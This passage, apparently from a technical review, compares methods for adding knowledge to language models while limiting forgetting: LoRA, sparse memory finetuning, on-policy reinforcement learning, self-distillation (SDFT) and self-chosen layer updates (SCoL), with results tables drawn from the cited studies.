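LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, but researchers disagree about whether this protects what the model had already learned. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that it does. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, a model with LoRA matrices of width 256 scored 0.617 on tests of earlier abilities, compared with 0.545 for a model trained by updating all its weights. After training on mathematics, the scores were almost the same, 0.616 with LoRA and 0.613 with full training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, though not in every case.

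Marek and colleagues found the opposite when they pretrained a model with 205 million weights on educational web pages and then trained it on mathematical text. The model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. According to *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), the 2024 study tested each method only at the learning rate where it learned best. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate learns less but also forgets less. When the 2026 researchers tested a range of rates, they could always find a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Marek and colleagues used a single low rate, 0.00001, for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because it usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning.

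Experiments with facts also conflict. In Kaplan and colleagues' test, LoRA preserved somewhat more known facts than full fine-tuning and learned the new ones equally well. But when Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-160M with STOC on half new and half replayed text, LoRA kept 51.4% of the old facts and learned 88.2% of the new ones, compared with 55.9% and 93.7% for full fine-tuning. LoRA doesn't reliably protect facts, and a comparison at one learning rate is weak evidence for or against it. None of the studies in this dispute compared the models with retrieval.

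### Updating a few memory slots

LoRA trains few weights, but they affect every input. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) instead update a small part of a large memory, chosen separately for each batch. Before pretraining a 1.3-billion-weight model, they replaced one of its feed-forward layers with a memory of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the model does four lookups, and each lookup reads only the 32 slots whose keys match best.

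Some slots help with grammar or other general tasks, so changing every slot that a new fact uses would still cause damage. The method therefore gives each slot a score:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is how often the current batch reads slot i, N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and n(i) is how many of those batches read the slot. With a sample of 1,000 batches, the logarithm is about 4.6 for a slot that only nine of them read, and zero for a slot that all of them read, which makes that slot's score zero. Training then changes only the values in the highest-scoring slots. The main test of single facts used the top 500.

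In that test, the models learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each from a batch of paraphrases. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the models on Natural Questions, a different set of factual questions. Scores fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory, although all three methods learned the new facts about equally well. These percentages are relative to a low starting score, since the ordinary model's F₁ seems to have been only about 0.14 before training.

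Sparse memory used SGD, which applies the plain gradient update, while the other two methods used AdamW. When the other two used SGD instead, they forgot less but also learned less. Lin and colleagues report that sparse memory still forgot less when all three used AdamW, so the optimizer can't explain the whole difference in forgetting.

The paraphrases of a fact and the question about it typically shared 100 to 500 slots, but the model could often learn the fact by updating only some of them. For example, it needed to update only 25 of the 169 shared slots to learn the name of the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp*. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for facts like these, but they did not test it.

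#### Adding the memory to a finished model

Most existing models have no such memory. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) replaced three feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with memory layers, then trained these on general conversations to repair the damage caused by the replacement. It reports that the model could then learn trivia facts with little forgetting. A more careful follow-up, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), compared adding a memory beside the feed-forward layers with replacing them. It used 60,000 medical exam questions for training and measured forgetting with trivia questions and with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

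| Method | Medical exam questions | Trivia questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory replaces three layers | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Memory added beside three layers | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

With the added memory, the model forgot almost nothing, but it also learned only about half as much as with LoRA. LoRA might have caused just as little forgetting if the researchers had stopped training at the same score or used a lower learning rate. The result also depended on how they chose the slots. The table gives results for a new rule that compares how often the model reads each slot when processing the batch and when processing general text. With the scoring formula from Lin and colleagues, the same model gained only 0.2 points on the medical questions. Neither follow-up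 included retrieval, and exam scores don't measure how many particular facts a model learned.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Training is on-policy when it uses text that the current version of the model has just written. Reinforcement learning is often on-policy. The model writes several answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry and using software tools. A 3-billion-weight model kept nearly all its earlier abilities after reinforcement learning, but lost some after supervised fine-tuning that reached similar scores on the new tasks.

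They looked for the cause in a small network that had to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. Forgetting closely tracked how far the network's outputs on the new task had moved from the original outputs, as measured by KL divergence, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect prediction). The Fisher-weighted change in the weights, which EWC penalises, predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of 0.58. In the language models, the fit with KL divergence was weaker but still substantial, with an R² of 0.71.

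On-policy training tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose any even digit is an acceptable answer, and the model sees an image of a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 40%, "8" a probability of 10% and odd digits the other 50%. Keeping only the even digits and rescaling their probabilities gives 80% for "4" and 20% for "8". The divergence from the original is log 2, or 0.69, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Training the model to always answer "8" would raise it to log 10, or 2.3. When the researchers chose labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

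This explanation suggests that reinforcement learning will help less with new facts. If a model gives "Tromsø" a probability of one in a million as Torvane's hometown, it will almost never write the right answer, so reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward. Any distribution that always gives the right answer also has a divergence of at least 13.8 from the original model. The experiments tested skills rather than new facts and did not include retrieval.

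#### A teacher with the fact in its prompt

Self-distillation can get around this problem by letting the prompt supply the fact during training. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version SDFT. It works like the online distillation in the Baseten experiments: the student writes answers and learns to match a teacher that has an example answer or source text in its prompt. In its basic form, the loss is

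L = KL( p(answer | question) ‖ p(answer | question, source) )

The researchers found that reversing the order of the two distributions worked better in practice. This method differs from Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, where the teacher doesn't have the new fact and only helps the student keep its old answers.

The test of SDFT used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to know about. In the retrieval comparison, the model always received the right article, so there were no search errors. Strict scoring required every detail to be right, while lenient scoring accepted correct but incomplete answers. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025, depended on the new facts without mentioning them.

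| Method | Strict | Lenient | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training or article | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

SDFT therefore nearly matched an ideal form of retrieval, on both direct and indirect questions. This is strong evidence that weights can hold a modest set of facts in a usable form. But the articles all concerned one subject, and the researchers did not train the model on other facts afterwards, so the test can't show that the facts were consolidated. Their evidence that SDFT reduces forgetting comes from tests on skills, including one in which a model learned three skills in turn and kept them all.

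The Baseten results with sequences of facts were less encouraging. A fixed teacher worked better in those experiments than one that changed with the student. SDFT's teacher also changes, but more slowly, because its weights are a running average of the student's.

SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model uses its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points better with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion. The student can also pick up habits from the teacher, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when its own prompt contains no source text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented this.

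### Letting the model choose where to write

A model might also learn which of its own layers to change. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (SCoL), Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to do this. The model reads a passage and lists up to 10 of its 28 layers. The training program adds LoRA matrices to those layers, trains the matrices on statements that follow from the passage, and merges them into the weights. The updated model then chooses the layers for the next passage.

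To teach the model to choose well, the researchers tried ten lists for each passage and gave each one the reward

r = u − λf

where u is accuracy on questions about the current passage and f is the average drop in accuracy on earlier passages. They kept the update with the highest reward and later trained the original model to prefer the better lists. After this preparation, the model processed 100 new passages in a row, choosing one list for each.

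| Method | Accuracy right after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No passage and no training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary training in sequence | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the forgetting term | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last 10 layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

SCoL retained far more than ordinary sequential training. But by the end, its accuracy on earlier passages was about 8 points lower than that of the original model, which had never seen them. Choosing layers for each passage barely improved retention compared with always changing the last ten layers, although it helped the model learn each passage at first.

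The layers SCoL chose included 45% of those with the highest Fisher information for the new passage, compared with 36% expected by chance. EWC, by contrast, uses Fisher information to find weights that matter for old material and limit changes to them. SCoL's reward discourages forgetting, but SCoL may mostly be choosing the layers where the new passage is easiest to learn.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues also compared SCoL with putting a whole document in the prompt. For documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model answered 42.3% of questions correctly after SCoL had trained it on the text piece by piece, and 38.0% with the full text in its prompt. For documents up to twice as long, the scores were 37.0% and 35.5%. These differences are small, and the tests used only 40 shorter and 20 longer documents. The researchers did not test a retrieval system, which could have given the model just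 the relevant passages.
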